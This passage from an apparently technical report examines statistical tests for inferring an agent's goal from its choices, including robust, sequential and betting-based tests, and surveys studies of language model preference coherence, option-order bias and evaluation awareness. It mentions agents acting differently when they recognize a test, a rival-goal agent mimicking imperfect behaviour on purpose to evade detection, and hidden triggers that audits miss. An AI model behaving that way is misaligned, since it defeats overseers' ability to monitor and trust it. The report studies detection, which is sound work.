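|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 0.118 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.01053 | 0.01062 | 0.0279 | 0.0294 |
| Total variation | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.0016 | 0.0100 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

The agent with slips is closer to P1 in KL divergence, closer to P0 in total variation and Euclidean distance, and almost equally far from both in Hellinger distance. The measures disagree because KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratios and total variation by their differences. As the slip rate rises, the agent becomes closer to P1 than to P0 at a slip rate of 2.1 percent in KL divergence, 3.0 percent in Hellinger distance, and 5.2 percent in total variation and Euclidean distance.

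Total variation isn't always more favorable to the true goal. For example, the agent with the lower β takes b in 24 percent of its choices instead of 10, which makes it closer to P1 by every measure except Hellinger distance, where the margin is small.

Park and colleagues argue that KL divergence is often a bad choice because tiny changes in R can change which candidate is closer. Suppose a coin lands heads once in a million tosses, and the candidates are a coin that never lands heads and a fair coin. The fair coin is closer in KL divergence because the never-heads coin makes heads impossible. Yet a thousand tosses of the real coin will almost certainly show only tails. Likewise, an agent that chooses between two actions and errs once in a million choices is closer in KL divergence to random choice than to a policy that never errs.

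One of their alternatives is the family of density power divergences, which have a parameter γ and range from KL divergence at γ = 0 to squared Euclidean distance at γ = 1. (They call this parameter β, but this report uses β for the Boltzmann model.) For a badly misspecified model they recommend a γ above 0.05. The agent with 3 percent slips becomes closer to P0 only at a γ of about 0.25, so the recommendation alone would not determine which goal model is closer.

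### Exact and approximate tests

The density power divergences allow an exact test of relative fit because the difference between the two divergences is again the average of a score that the observer can compute for each choice. Total variation and Hellinger distance have no such score. With three actions, the observer could estimate R from the counts, but that becomes impractical with many actions and situations. For these distances, Park and colleagues test a stronger null hypothesis,

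ν·ρ(R, P0) ≤ ρ(R, P1),

where ν is 3 for total variation and √(3 + 2√2), about 2.41, for Hellinger distance. The error guarantee therefore covers only agents that are much closer to P0 than to P1.

The total variation test uses the event on which P0 exceeds P1 by the most, which in the example is a choice of a. The midpoint between the two nominal probabilities of a is 0.8495, and the test counts it against P0 if the agent takes a less often than that. To see where ν = 3 comes from, let D be the distance between P0 and P1:

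1. The midpoint exceeds R(a) by P0(a) − R(a) − D/2, which is at most TV(R, P0) − D/2.
2. By the triangle inequality, D is at least TV(R, P1) − TV(R, P0).
3. The excess is therefore at most half of 3·TV(R, P0) − TV(R, P1), which is zero or negative under the null hypothesis.

The agent with 3 percent slips falls outside this guarantee, because three times 0.030 is more than 0.072. In fact the test still tends to favor P0, since the agent takes a with probability 0.872. The guarantee covers slips onto c of up to 2.5 percent for total variation and 1.3 percent for Hellinger distance, but the average scores stay in P0's favor somewhat longer:

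| Test | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c | Slips onto c at which the average score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.117 | 0 | 4.605 | 2.1% |
| Hellinger, approximate | −0.031 | 0.010 | 0.906 | 2.8% |
| Density power, γ = 1 | −0.040 | 0.158 | 0.356 | 5.2% |
| Total variation, approximate | −0.151 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 5.5% |

Positive scores count against P0. One c offsets about 39 choices of a in the KL test, but fewer than six in the total variation test. However, b, which was harmless in the KL test, counts as heavily as c in the total variation test.

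Park and colleagues tested their methods by fitting ordinary normal distributions to contaminated normal data. In the simplest case, 99 percent of the data had a standard deviation of 1 and the rest had a standard deviation of 30. The normal distribution closest in KL divergence has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so contaminating one percent of the data roughly triples it. In 1,000 repetitions of each of three such cases, universal inference included the KL-closest distribution less often than promised. The KL test of relative fit reached the promised rate in large enough samples, and the density power version did better in small ones. In the most contaminated case, the approximate tests gave little information, because many normal distributions were within a factor ν of the best distance.

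They also estimated causal effects in three real datasets. When the model was nearly right, universal inference and the KL test gave similar confidence intervals. The data on the age and height of abalone were curved and had outliers, and there the KL intervals were much wider. Wider intervals are appropriate for a poor model, but the true effect size is unknown, so we can't tell from these datasets which intervals were correct.

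### Checking the fit after every choice

Vuong's test and Park and colleagues' guarantees require a sample size fixed in advance. If the drift is exactly zero and an observer computes V after every choice, V eventually exceeds any threshold with probability one. Park and colleagues leave sequential versions to future work, but earlier work on comparing forecasters already provides them, since each nominal policy in a goal test acts as a forecaster of the agent's next action.

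The simplest version multiplies the factors 1 + λ·d, where d is the score of a choice and λ is a fixed positive stake small enough to keep every factor above zero. If the mean of d is at most zero, the mean factor is at most one, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false rejection to α at any stopping time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) describes an e-process of this kind by Henzi and Ziegel.

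With KL scores and a stake of 0.76, the best stake against P1, the factors for a, b and c are 0.911, 1 and 4.50. They resemble Huber's clipped factors for 3 percent contamination (0.924, 1 and 3.13), but the guarantee for the KL factors holds for every R at least as close to P0 as to P1. If the agent follows P1, the test rejects after about 60 choices, ignoring overshoot. With the best stake for each of the other scores, it rejects after about 82 choices for Hellinger distance, 304 for the density power divergence and 521 for total variation.

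The drift is positive for the agent with 3 percent slips, so the KL guarantee no longer applies. At a stake of 0.76, the identity behind the bound α^h still limits the chance of rejecting G0 to about 5 percent. But at a stake of 0.084, the evidence grows and the test rejects G0 after roughly 3,000 choices. A sequential observer who wants to detect every difference in fit will therefore eventually reject this agent's true goal.

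If the agent's situation varies, the product test has a stricter null hypothesis, that P0 fits at least as well at every choice. Choe and Ramdas object that rejecting it shows only that P1 fitted better for at least one choice. They construct an e-process for the null hypothesis that, at every point in time, P0 fits at least as well on average over the choices so far. It assumes bounded scores but allows the agent's behavior to change in any way. Because it is so general, the test takes longer, and with KL scores the example needs at least 280 choices. When they compared two forecasters on 25,165 baseball games, they could establish which was better after about 10,000 games.

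In *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*, Dey, Martin and Williams (2024) keep the likelihood ratio but raise it to a power ω, which they call the learning rate. Their guarantee holds at any stopping time if ω is small enough for the powered ratio to have a mean of at most one. For two fixed policies, the largest such ω is the number h from the calculation of the actual error rate. This value falls to zero as the two policies become equally close to R, so no single ω works for every R in the null hypothesis. Dey and colleagues choose ω from the data and support this choice with simulations, not a proof.

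### When the better fit belongs to the wrong goal

The model that fits an agent's behavior better can still have the wrong goal. The agent that has the rewards of G0 but is unaware of action a is closer to P1 in all four measures, so switching between them does not help. For the agent with a β of 0.5, all four average scores count against P0. The Hellinger score does so because the Hellinger test is only approximate. With enough observed choices, every fixed-sample version of these tests rejects this agent's true goal, whereas Huber's clipped test for 3 percent contamination protects against this error.

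A defender of relative fit can argue that its conclusion is weaker but true. "P1 describes this agent better than P0" is true of the agent with a β of 0.5, and it is useful because the policy closer in KL divergence gives the agent's future choices a higher log probability on average. A bounded score also keeps rare actions from deciding the result alone. Relative fit is enough if the observer wants to predict the agent under similar conditions. It doesn't justify saying that the agent pursues G1, because an agent with a different goal may act differently once its options change.

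A finding that P1 is closer than P0 to the agent's policy rules out G0 if every policy that an agent with goal G0 might follow is closer to P0 than to P1. To conclude that the agent pursues G1, the observer must also know that it pursues either G0 or G1.

A bound on the agent's departures can guarantee the condition. If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the condition holds whenever every agent with goal G0 stays less than D/2 from P0, because R is then more than D/2 from P1. In the example, D/2 is 0.0495 in total variation, the same radius at which Huber's neighborhoods meet. The approximate test needs a tighter bound of D/(1 + ν), or about 0.025. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so an observer who uses it must bound the drift directly.

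An observer who knows such a bound can also use Huber's test. With a total variation radius of 0.025, the test rejects G0 after about 76 choices if the agent follows P1, compared with 521 for the total variation test of relative fit.

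## The case for testing a goal without a policy model

Huber's clipped test and the tests of relative fit both start from P0 and eventually reject the true goal of the agent that has the rewards of G0 but is unaware of action a. An observer can avoid using P0 by testing a consequence of the goal that should hold for any policy that serves G0 reasonably well. Action c is by far the worst action under G0, so an agent with this goal should seldom take it, whether it plans carefully, acts out of habit or overlooks some of its options.

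The null hypothesis can then be that, at every choice, the agent takes c with probability at most 5 percent, whatever happened before. Infinitely many policies satisfy this, including ones that change with experience, and the agent can divide its other choices between a and b in any way.

### Betting against a limit

To test such a limit, the observer gives each choice a score X that lies between known bounds and sets a limit m on its average. In the example, X is 1 for c and 0 for a or b, and m is 0.05. After each choice, the observer multiplies the evidence by

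1 + λ·(X − m).

λ is a positive stake small enough to keep the factor above zero, as in the sequential tests of relative fit. This score depends only on the goal, whereas the scores in those tests compared P1 with P0.

Suppose the agent obeys the limit. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of the next factor is

1 + λ·(E[X | past] − m) ≤ 1,

because the expected score is at most m and λ is positive. The evidence is therefore an e-process, and rejecting when it reaches 1/α keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below α for every policy that obeys the limit.

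The stake can depend on all earlier choices, because it is a fixed number once they are known, but it can't depend on the choice it applies to. An observer who saw the choice before staking could stake 20 whenever the agent took c and nothing otherwise. The factor would then be 20 or 1, and it would average 1.95 for an agent that takes c exactly 5 percent of the time.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops this method for any bounded score and allows dependent observations. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes ordinary anytime validity, which assumes a fixed process behind the data, from an adaptive kind, which allows that process to change. E-processes of the adaptive kind are exactly the products of factors whose expectation, given the past, is at most one. The betting test has this form, so,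 like Huber's, it remains valid for an agent whose behavior changes during the test, if the agent stays within the limit.

Using such a simple factor does not weaken the test. *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024) proves that for any other e-value for a bounded mean, some bet of this form gives a value at least as large on every possible outcome, even over several rounds. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) covers the one-sided case, where the null hypothesis is that the mean is at most m. A more powerful test must therefore assume more about the agent than a limit on its average score.

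### The 5 percent limit in the example

The best stake against an agent that follows P1 is about 1.05. With this stake, a choice of c doubles the evidence, and a choice of a or b multiplies it by 0.947. Under P1 the log of the evidence grows by 0.0207 per choice on average, so with α = 0.01 the test rejects G0 after about 223 choices, plus at most 34 more because of overshoot.

For an agent that takes c exactly 5 percent of the time, the chance of a false rejection is between 0.5 and 1 percent. For the agent with 3 percent slips, the identity behind the bound α^h gives a chance of at most about 1 in 20,000. The agent with a β of 0.5 and the agent that is unaware of a take c less often, so a false rejection is even less likely for them. The test also protects every other Boltzmann agent with the rewards of G0 and a β of at least 0.38.

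One might blame the increase from 12.5 choices to 223 on the decision to ignore the difference between a and b, but almost none of it comes from there. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the probability that P0 gives to c, the betting test would need about 12.6 choices. The delay comes from the size of the allowance:

| Limit on c | Best stake against P1 | Factor for c | Factor for a or b | Choices to reject if the agent follows P1 |
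|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.09 | 10 | 0.909 | 32 |
| 2% | 4.08 | 5 | 0.918 | 55 |
| 3% | 2.41 | 3.33 | 0.928 | 87 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 2 | 0.947 | 223 |
| 7% | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.968 | 748 |

Huber's 3 percent contamination allows at most 3.1 percent for c. With that limit, the betting test needs about 91 choices and Huber's clipped test needs 90, so the clipped test's assumptions about a and b save only one choice here. The saving would be large if the two goals differed mainly in how they ranked a and b, and in that case a test based only on a limit on c might detect nothing.

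### Limiting the average loss

A limit on one action also misses other ways of failing to serve the goal. An agent that always takes b never breaks the limit on c, even though b earns much less reward than a under G0. To detect such an agent, the observer can limit the average loss, where the loss is the amount by which an action's reward under G0 falls short of the best available. The loss is 0 for a, 2.20 for b and 6.80 for c.

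| Agent | Goal | Share of c | Average loss under G0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows P0 | G0 | 0.1% | 0.23 |
| 3 percent slips onto c | G0 | 3.1% | 0.42 |
| β = 0.5 | G0 | 2.4% | 0.70 |
| Unaware of a | G0 | 1.0% | 2.24 |
| Follows P1 | G1 | 10% | 0.90 |

With a limit of 0.5 and the best stake, the test catches the agent that follows P1 after about 170 choices and protects the agent with slips against false rejection. But it rejects the true goal of the agent with a β of 0.5 after about 316 choices. Raising the limit to 0.75 protects that agent too, but the test then needs about 1,570 choices to catch the agent that follows P1.

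Any limit on the average loss that lets the agent unaware of a pass will also let the agent that follows P1 pass, because the unaware agent has the higher average loss under G0. The unaware agent behaves almost the same as an agent that prefers b to everything else, so an observer cannot tell from these choices alone whether an agent overlooks a or dislikes it. The observer has to decide which failures still count as pursuing the goal, and does so by choosing the score and the limit.

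An observer can also test several limits together. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) places a separate stake on each of several scores within one factor, and the proof of validity is still one line long.

### Stakes without a rival policy

The best stake depends on P1, which the observer may not know. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, learn the stake from earlier observations with a standard online optimization method. If the average score differs by Δ from its value under the null hypothesis, the expected time to rejection is on the order of (1/Δ²)·ln(1/(αΔ²)), a result they credit to Chugg and colleagues. Their stakes never exceed 0.5. In the example, a constant stake of 0.5 would catch the agent that follows P1 after about 286 choices instead of 223, so a poor stake causes a fairly small delay.

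Bharti and colleagues mainly study how to combine many streams of data, such as a medical system's results on different kinds of scan. The usual method tracks the strongest stream and raises the threshold in proportion to the number of streams. Multiplying the evidence from all the streams can be much faster when many of them depart from the null hypothesis. An observer with several limits on the same choices can't safely multiply the evidence, because the bets are not independent. Averaging is safe, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

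A behavioral model can still help set the stakes. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates what share of a fixed set of questions a new language model answers correctly, using the records of older models to predict its answers. Wrong predictions slow the estimate but do not invalidate its error guarantee. Hsu and Shekhar also find that wrong predictions harm a method based on likelihood ratios more than one based on bets. In a goal test, a wrong P1 would likewise lead to a poor stake and a longer test, but would not increase the guaranteed error rate.

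### A working test with an allowance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test of whether a language model's behavior has changed by more than a tolerated amount, for example after further training. The test looks for a change in behavior rather than a goal, but its null hypothesis also contains every distribution within that tolerance.

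The test gives the same prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier responses, tries to give higher values to the original model's scores than to the current model's. For a pair of scores b and b′, the test multiplies the evidence by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

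where ε is the tolerance. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two models by the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network in a given class can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above one. A badly trained network therefore makes the test slow but can't raise the false alarm rate above α.

They first tried a tolerance of zero on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With α at 5 percent and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected almost 80 percent of cases even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

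To evaluate the test with a tolerance, they trained five versions of Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity, which nevertheless made the model more toxic on average. They set the smallest tolerance to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run, but it detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance. In a separate translation experiment, they set the tolerance to 0.0072, the distance between two ways of prompting the same model. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

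One version of Llama 3 set off 3 alarms in 24 runs at two tolerances above its estimated distance, a rate of 12.5 percent. This is weak evidence of a fault, because at a true rate of 5 percent, three or more alarms in 24 runs occur about 12 percent of the time. The estimated distances for some other models also kept rising as Richter and colleagues used more data, so this model's true distance may have been above the tolerance, in which case the alarms were correct.

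If the test divides by e^ε, it can fail to detect a changed model however long it runs. The guarantee of eventual detection requires the average log factor to be positive. If the true distance is D, this average is at most ln(1 + D) − ε, which is negative when ε is only slightly below D. The factor 1 + λ·(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε) would avoid this problem, because some small stake λ makes the evidence grow whenever D is above ε.

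Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate. The test also needs a scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for behavior such as deception. A goal test, by contrast, can use the rewards of G0 as its score.

### Does any goal explain the choices?

Economists can test without a policy model whether any goal at all explains an agent's choices, which is a broader question than whether a particular goal does. Suppose a shopper buys two apples when an apple costs $2 and a loaf of bread $1, and buys two loaves when the prices are reversed. Each time, the other purchase would have cost half as much, so no utility function under which more is better can explain both purchases. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of prices and purchases fits some such utility function exactly when it contains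 no contradictory cycle of this kind.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's theorem to radars that adapt their signals to what they sense. The observer measures the radar's responses with error, which can create a cycle where none exists. The detector therefore computes T, the smallest relaxation of Afriat's conditions that the measured data satisfy. It rejects utility maximization if noise alone would produce a discrepancy as large as T with probability at most γ.

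The proof that false alarms have probability at most γ is short. If the radar maximizes a utility function, its true responses satisfy Afriat's conditions exactly. The measured responses then satisfy the conditions when these are relaxed by M, the largest discrepancy that the noise produced between any two observations. T therefore can't be larger than M, so comparing T with the distribution of M gives the bound. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) has an earlier version of this detector and another for when the radar mismeasures the observer's actions.

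The guarantee covers every utility function under which more is better and needs no action probabilities. But the observer must know the distribution of the noise. This noise is only measurement error, so the radar's actual responses must be perfectly optimal. An observer who wanted to treat an agent's slips as noise would have to specify their distribution, which would require a model of the agent's behavior. The detector also works on a fixed dataset, and an agent that maximizes the utility of G1 passes as easily as one that maximizes the utility of G0.

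Krishnamurthy notes that a few mistaken choices can make a person's whole record fail Afriat's test, and he describes several measures of how close a record comes to passing. The Houtman–Maks index, for example, is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another. Requiring an index of at least 95 percent would resemble the 5 percent limit on c. But the index is hard to compute for large datasets, and Krishnamurthy gives no error rate for a test based on it.

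### The limit is also an assumption

One objection to the betting test is that its 5 percent limit is also a claim about how well an agent with G0 pursues its goal. If such an agent takes c in 6 percent of its choices, the chance of a false rejection is between 6 and 9 percent instead of at most 1 percent. If it takes c in more than 7.2 percent of its choices, the evidence against the true goal grows without limit.

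Like the radius in Huber's test, the limit must hold at every choice, so a low average isn't enough. Suppose an agent takes c with probability one half in each of its first ten choices and never in the next ninety. Its average is 5 percent, but the test rejects G0 during the first ten choices in 17 percent of runs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an argument that bounds the error when the limit can be violated. Evidence frozen just before the first choice that violates the limit is still an e-process, so the chance of a false rejection before that point is at most α. So if an agent with G0 ever exceeds the limit with probability at most η, the total chance of a false rejection is at most α + η.

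Another objection is that the test can have low power. Because it allows for imperfect pursuit of G0, it can fail to reject an agent with a different goal that imitates this pursuit imperfectly. For example, an agent with goal G1 that takes c in 4 percent of its choices will probably never trigger a rejection, and it may behave this way on purpose. Krishnamurthy reports that a radar can do much to hide its utility function from Afriat's test with a small loss in performance.

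The argument for this test is that one limit is easier to justify than a whole distribution. P0 gives c a probability of exactly 0.001, while the limit allows anything up to fifty times that. The guarantee still holds if the agent serves G0 better than expected, and mistakes about a and b don't affect it. I find this argument convincing when one action is clearly disastrous for the goal, but less so when the goal ranks the options only slightly differently from its rivals.

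The observer can also run the test for every possible limit with the same stakes and report all the limits that the evidence rules out. If an agent takes c 50 times in 500 choices, a constant stake of 1.05 rules out every limit up to 6 percent. The evidence against a higher limit is never stronger than that against a lower one, so readers can apply their own limit afterwards without raising the error rate.

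An observer can also check a proposed limit on agents whose goals are known. *agent-risk* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's rate of harmful outcomes is below a limit, using only a record of which outcomes were harmful. It measures evidence by the likelihood ratio between a hoped-for low rate and the limit. If the hoped-for rate for c is 0.1 percent, 92 choices in a row without c show at the one percent level that an agent takes c less than 5 percent of the time. This result holds for the agent whose choices the observer counted, and it supports a limit for another agent only if the two pursue the goal about equally well.

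## First dispute: how far agents depart from the model, and whether a bound can be known

The observer chooses Huber's radius and the 5 percent limit on c, and no theorem establishes whether real agents stay within them. To justify these choices, the observer would have to know how far agents that pursue G0 depart from P0 in each situation, and whether they depart toward actions that G1 makes more likely. Since 2025, researchers have published many measurements of language models and other trained agents. Some suggest that a simple behavioral model fits well, while others show departures many times larger than a robust test can tolerate. No published study appears to have directly measured how far agents with known goals depart from P0.

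### How well one utility function fits repeated choices

A language model that answers with a single token, such as one letter, follows the Boltzmann formula by construction, with its score for each token in place of β·Q. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly the random utility model of economics, in which an agent takes the option with the highest sum of a fixed utility and a random term. The formula can fit almost any choice probabilities on a single menu of options, so the testable claim is that one utility function produces the scores on many menus.

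One study offered twelve language models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and fitted a utility with one parameter for risk aversion. For the seven models whose scores could be read, this utility explained 89 to 98 percent of the variance in score differences. For the other five, only sampled choices were available, and the pseudo-R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it.

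Neither statistic measures the distance between policies. A pseudo-R² is low for any agent whose choices are very noisy, even one that follows a Boltzmann policy exactly. An R² close to one doesn't show which actions the remaining error falls on, and the result in the three-action example depends on whether it falls on c.

Buchanan and Foster's other checks found larger departures. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than the first two should leave the odds between those two unchanged. On an index that equals 1 when the odds stay the same, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15. An observer who inferred a nominal policy from two-option menus could therefore be badly wrong about three-option menus.

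*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a random utility model better as the models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the same dataset and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often as it becomes more desirable. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 percent of the comparisons, and in 58.6 percent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3 percent with reasoning. The standard is strict, since one changed answer in 20 can make a sequence of seven fail, but the results don't support the idea that larger models are more coherent.

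A utility that fits a model's choices in one format may also fail in another. The utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) predicted more than 85 percent of held-out comparisons for every combination of model and subject, yet the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) computes the share of a model's decisions that are optimal under the costs the model states or its choices imply. The remaining share is a kind of slip rate, but it is measured against costs inferred from the model rather than a goal the researchers know.

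In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) come closer to a goal test because they trained the agents themselves. Each of their 108 agents learned to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze. Brown and Young then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 episodes per pair, and fitted a score to every object. For 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, Boltzmann probabilities computed from these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

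This result concerns only the direction of a preference, so a model that predicts 60 percent when the true share is 95 percent counts as correct. Also, a probability near one half estimated from one hundred episodes has a standard error of five percentage points, which is about the radius at which the total variation neighborhoods in the example meet.

### Requested and actual frequencies

Researchers can directly measure how far a language model's answers depart from a distribution if they tell it which probabilities to produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, a total variation distance of 0.3 from the request. The distance averaged 0.52 over five such target distributions. When they asked GPT-4o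 to write the distribution down instead, the average distance was 0.03.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some targets, the favored answer scored more than 14 above the next one. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the maximum available is 2. Other experiments found similar failures. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every distribution test when each sample came from a separate request. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reported failures even with only two outcomes.

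These distances are far larger than any radius that would work in the three-action example, but they don't apply directly to a goal test, because an instruction to randomize isn't a goal and settling on a single answer can be harmless. An agent with goal G0 that always takes a is 0.101 from P0 in total variation, twice the largest usable radius, yet every choice it makes is evidence for G0. If the agent always takes c instead, the test goes badly wrong. Jang and colleagues' figures cannot show how often an agent with a known goal would settle on an action that is bad for that goal.

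### Wording and option order

The order of options in a menu is irrelevant to almost any goal, so its effect on choices is purely a departure from the nominal policy. Buchanan and Foster measured this effect by offering models two identical portfolios labeled with letters. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means that both letters are equally likely to be chosen, so they were more than 19 times as likely to choose one letter as the other.

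*Maya a1* (2026) reports much smaller effects for one of the same models, Gemma 4 31B. Rotating the list of answers in a classification task changed the model's classification of at most 2.4 percent of items. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Most of these items had a clear answer, whereas only the order can decide a choice between identical portfolios.

How much the position effect matters to a goal test depends on how it combines with the rewards. Buchanan and Foster treat position as a constant added to an option's score. If the position of c added 3.4 to its score, an agent with the rewards of G0 and β = 1 would take c in 2.9 percent of its choices, which is enough to make the drift of the unclipped test positive. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 on the index, which corresponds to an added constant of 7.6. However, Buchanan and Foster report that the effect appears only among nearly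 identical options, so such a large constant may not apply when one option is as bad as c.

An observer can't apply a standard correction, because the effect of option order varies in direction. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), most language models that compared two versions of a text with advertising leaned toward the second version, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned toward the first. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but GPT-5 mini leaned toward the first option by up to 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, and toward the last by up to 23.3 points under a yes/no question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that innocuous changes to a prompt can strengthen or weaken such biases.

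### When an agent recognizes a test

All these measurements come from tests, and an agent may behave differently when it recognizes one. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how language models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models.

Other evidence points to small effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that editing a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested has at most small effects on its answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found that only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above one percent, where the gap is the difference between how often a model follows requests when it believes it is being observed and when it doesn't.

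These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model's written comments are a poor measure of whether it can distinguish tests from ordinary prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5 percent of their reasoning traces under every condition. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on internal activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models examined.

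The change can also go either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it sees that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed stated test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made misaligned actions more likely. This is a problem for an observer who wants a radius, because agents may depart less from the model while the observer measures them than while they are at work. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

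### Slips that recur in the same situation

An agent's departures may occur at random at each choice, or they may recur whenever the agent meets the same situation. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured both kinds for JEV, a model that judges pairs of statements. JEV picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of 493 identical repeat requests. Swapping the order of the two statements changed the winner in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another. Most of these departures must therefore recur.

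In the second study, the average bias toward one position was only 0.003 in probability because the flips went in both directions, so the average understates how much order matters. *CCD-Bench* (2025) also found negligible position effects averaged over 17 models and 2,182 dilemmas, but that average can't rule out strong effects in single dilemmas.

The random term in a fitted choice model can hide departures that recur every time the same dilemma is repeated. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) explains that when a language model always gives its top-scoring answer, the random term stands for unobserved variation across dilemmas, not randomness in repeated answers to the same one. A fitted β then describes how often the utility fails to predict the answer over a set of dilemmas, but in any single dilemma the utility fails either always or never.

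This matters because a robust test needs a bound on the chance of a slip given everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent with goal G0 meets 100 equally common situations, all with the nominal policies P0 and P1. In 98 of them it follows P0, and in the other two it always takes c. Its average slip rate is 2 percent, so an observer who clips for 3 percent contamination seems to have a margin. The actual error rate depends on how the situations arrive:

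- If each choice comes from a situation drawn at random, independently of the earlier ones, the chance of a slip at the next choice is always 2 percent. The one percent guarantee holds.
- If the observer draws one situation at random and repeats it, there is a 2 percent chance that it is one of the bad two. Each choice then multiplies the evidence against G0 by 3.13, and the test rejects G0 at the fifth choice. The false rejection rate is 2 percent, twice the promised level.
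- If the two bad situations make up 6 percent of the choices during the test, because the agent's surroundings have changed since the measurement, the drift is positive. The clipped test eventually rejects the true goal with probability one.

If the agent slipped independently 2 percent of the time, it would choose c five times in a row with a probability of about 4 in a billion. When slips recur, it makes those five choices every time it is in a bad situation. In that situation, the agent is 0.999 from P0 in total variation, and no usable neighborhood contains its policy.

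An average slip rate can therefore support a guarantee only when situations are drawn at random from a stated mix. If the nominal policies differ between situations, the observer must average the likelihood factors instead of the slip rates, because a slip weakens the guarantee more where P1/P0 is large.

Recurring slips also make a measurement less informative. To show with 99 percent confidence that an agent always takes c in fewer than 3 percent of situations, an observer needs to draw 152 situations at random and find none in which it always takes c. Asking about ten situations fifteen times each gives almost as many choices, but it can't rule out that the agent always takes c in up to 37 percent of situations.

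Shuffling the options at every choice makes recurring errors caused by their order closer to independent. Jang and colleagues shuffled order and wording in simulated opinion surveys, which reduced the distance between the simulated and human answers by 21 percent. But an observer can shuffle only features known to be irrelevant, and shuffling doesn't help with an option that the agent always overlooks.

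### Why the choices under test can't supply epsilon

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) state in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that the radius ε cannot be estimated from the observations (here, the agent's choices) when the contaminating distribution is unspecified. They credit this result to their earlier work and conclude that Huber's test isn't applicable in practice, because its clipping constants depend on ε.

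The three-action example shows why. The policy of the agent with 3 percent slips is a mixture of 97 percent P0 and 3 percent c. The same policy is also a mixture of 90 percent P0 and 10 percent of some other distribution, and the share of P0 can be lowered all the way to zero. A guarantee needs an upper limit on ε, but the action probabilities give only a lower limit, which is one minus the smallest ratio R(x)/P0(x), or 3 percent here.

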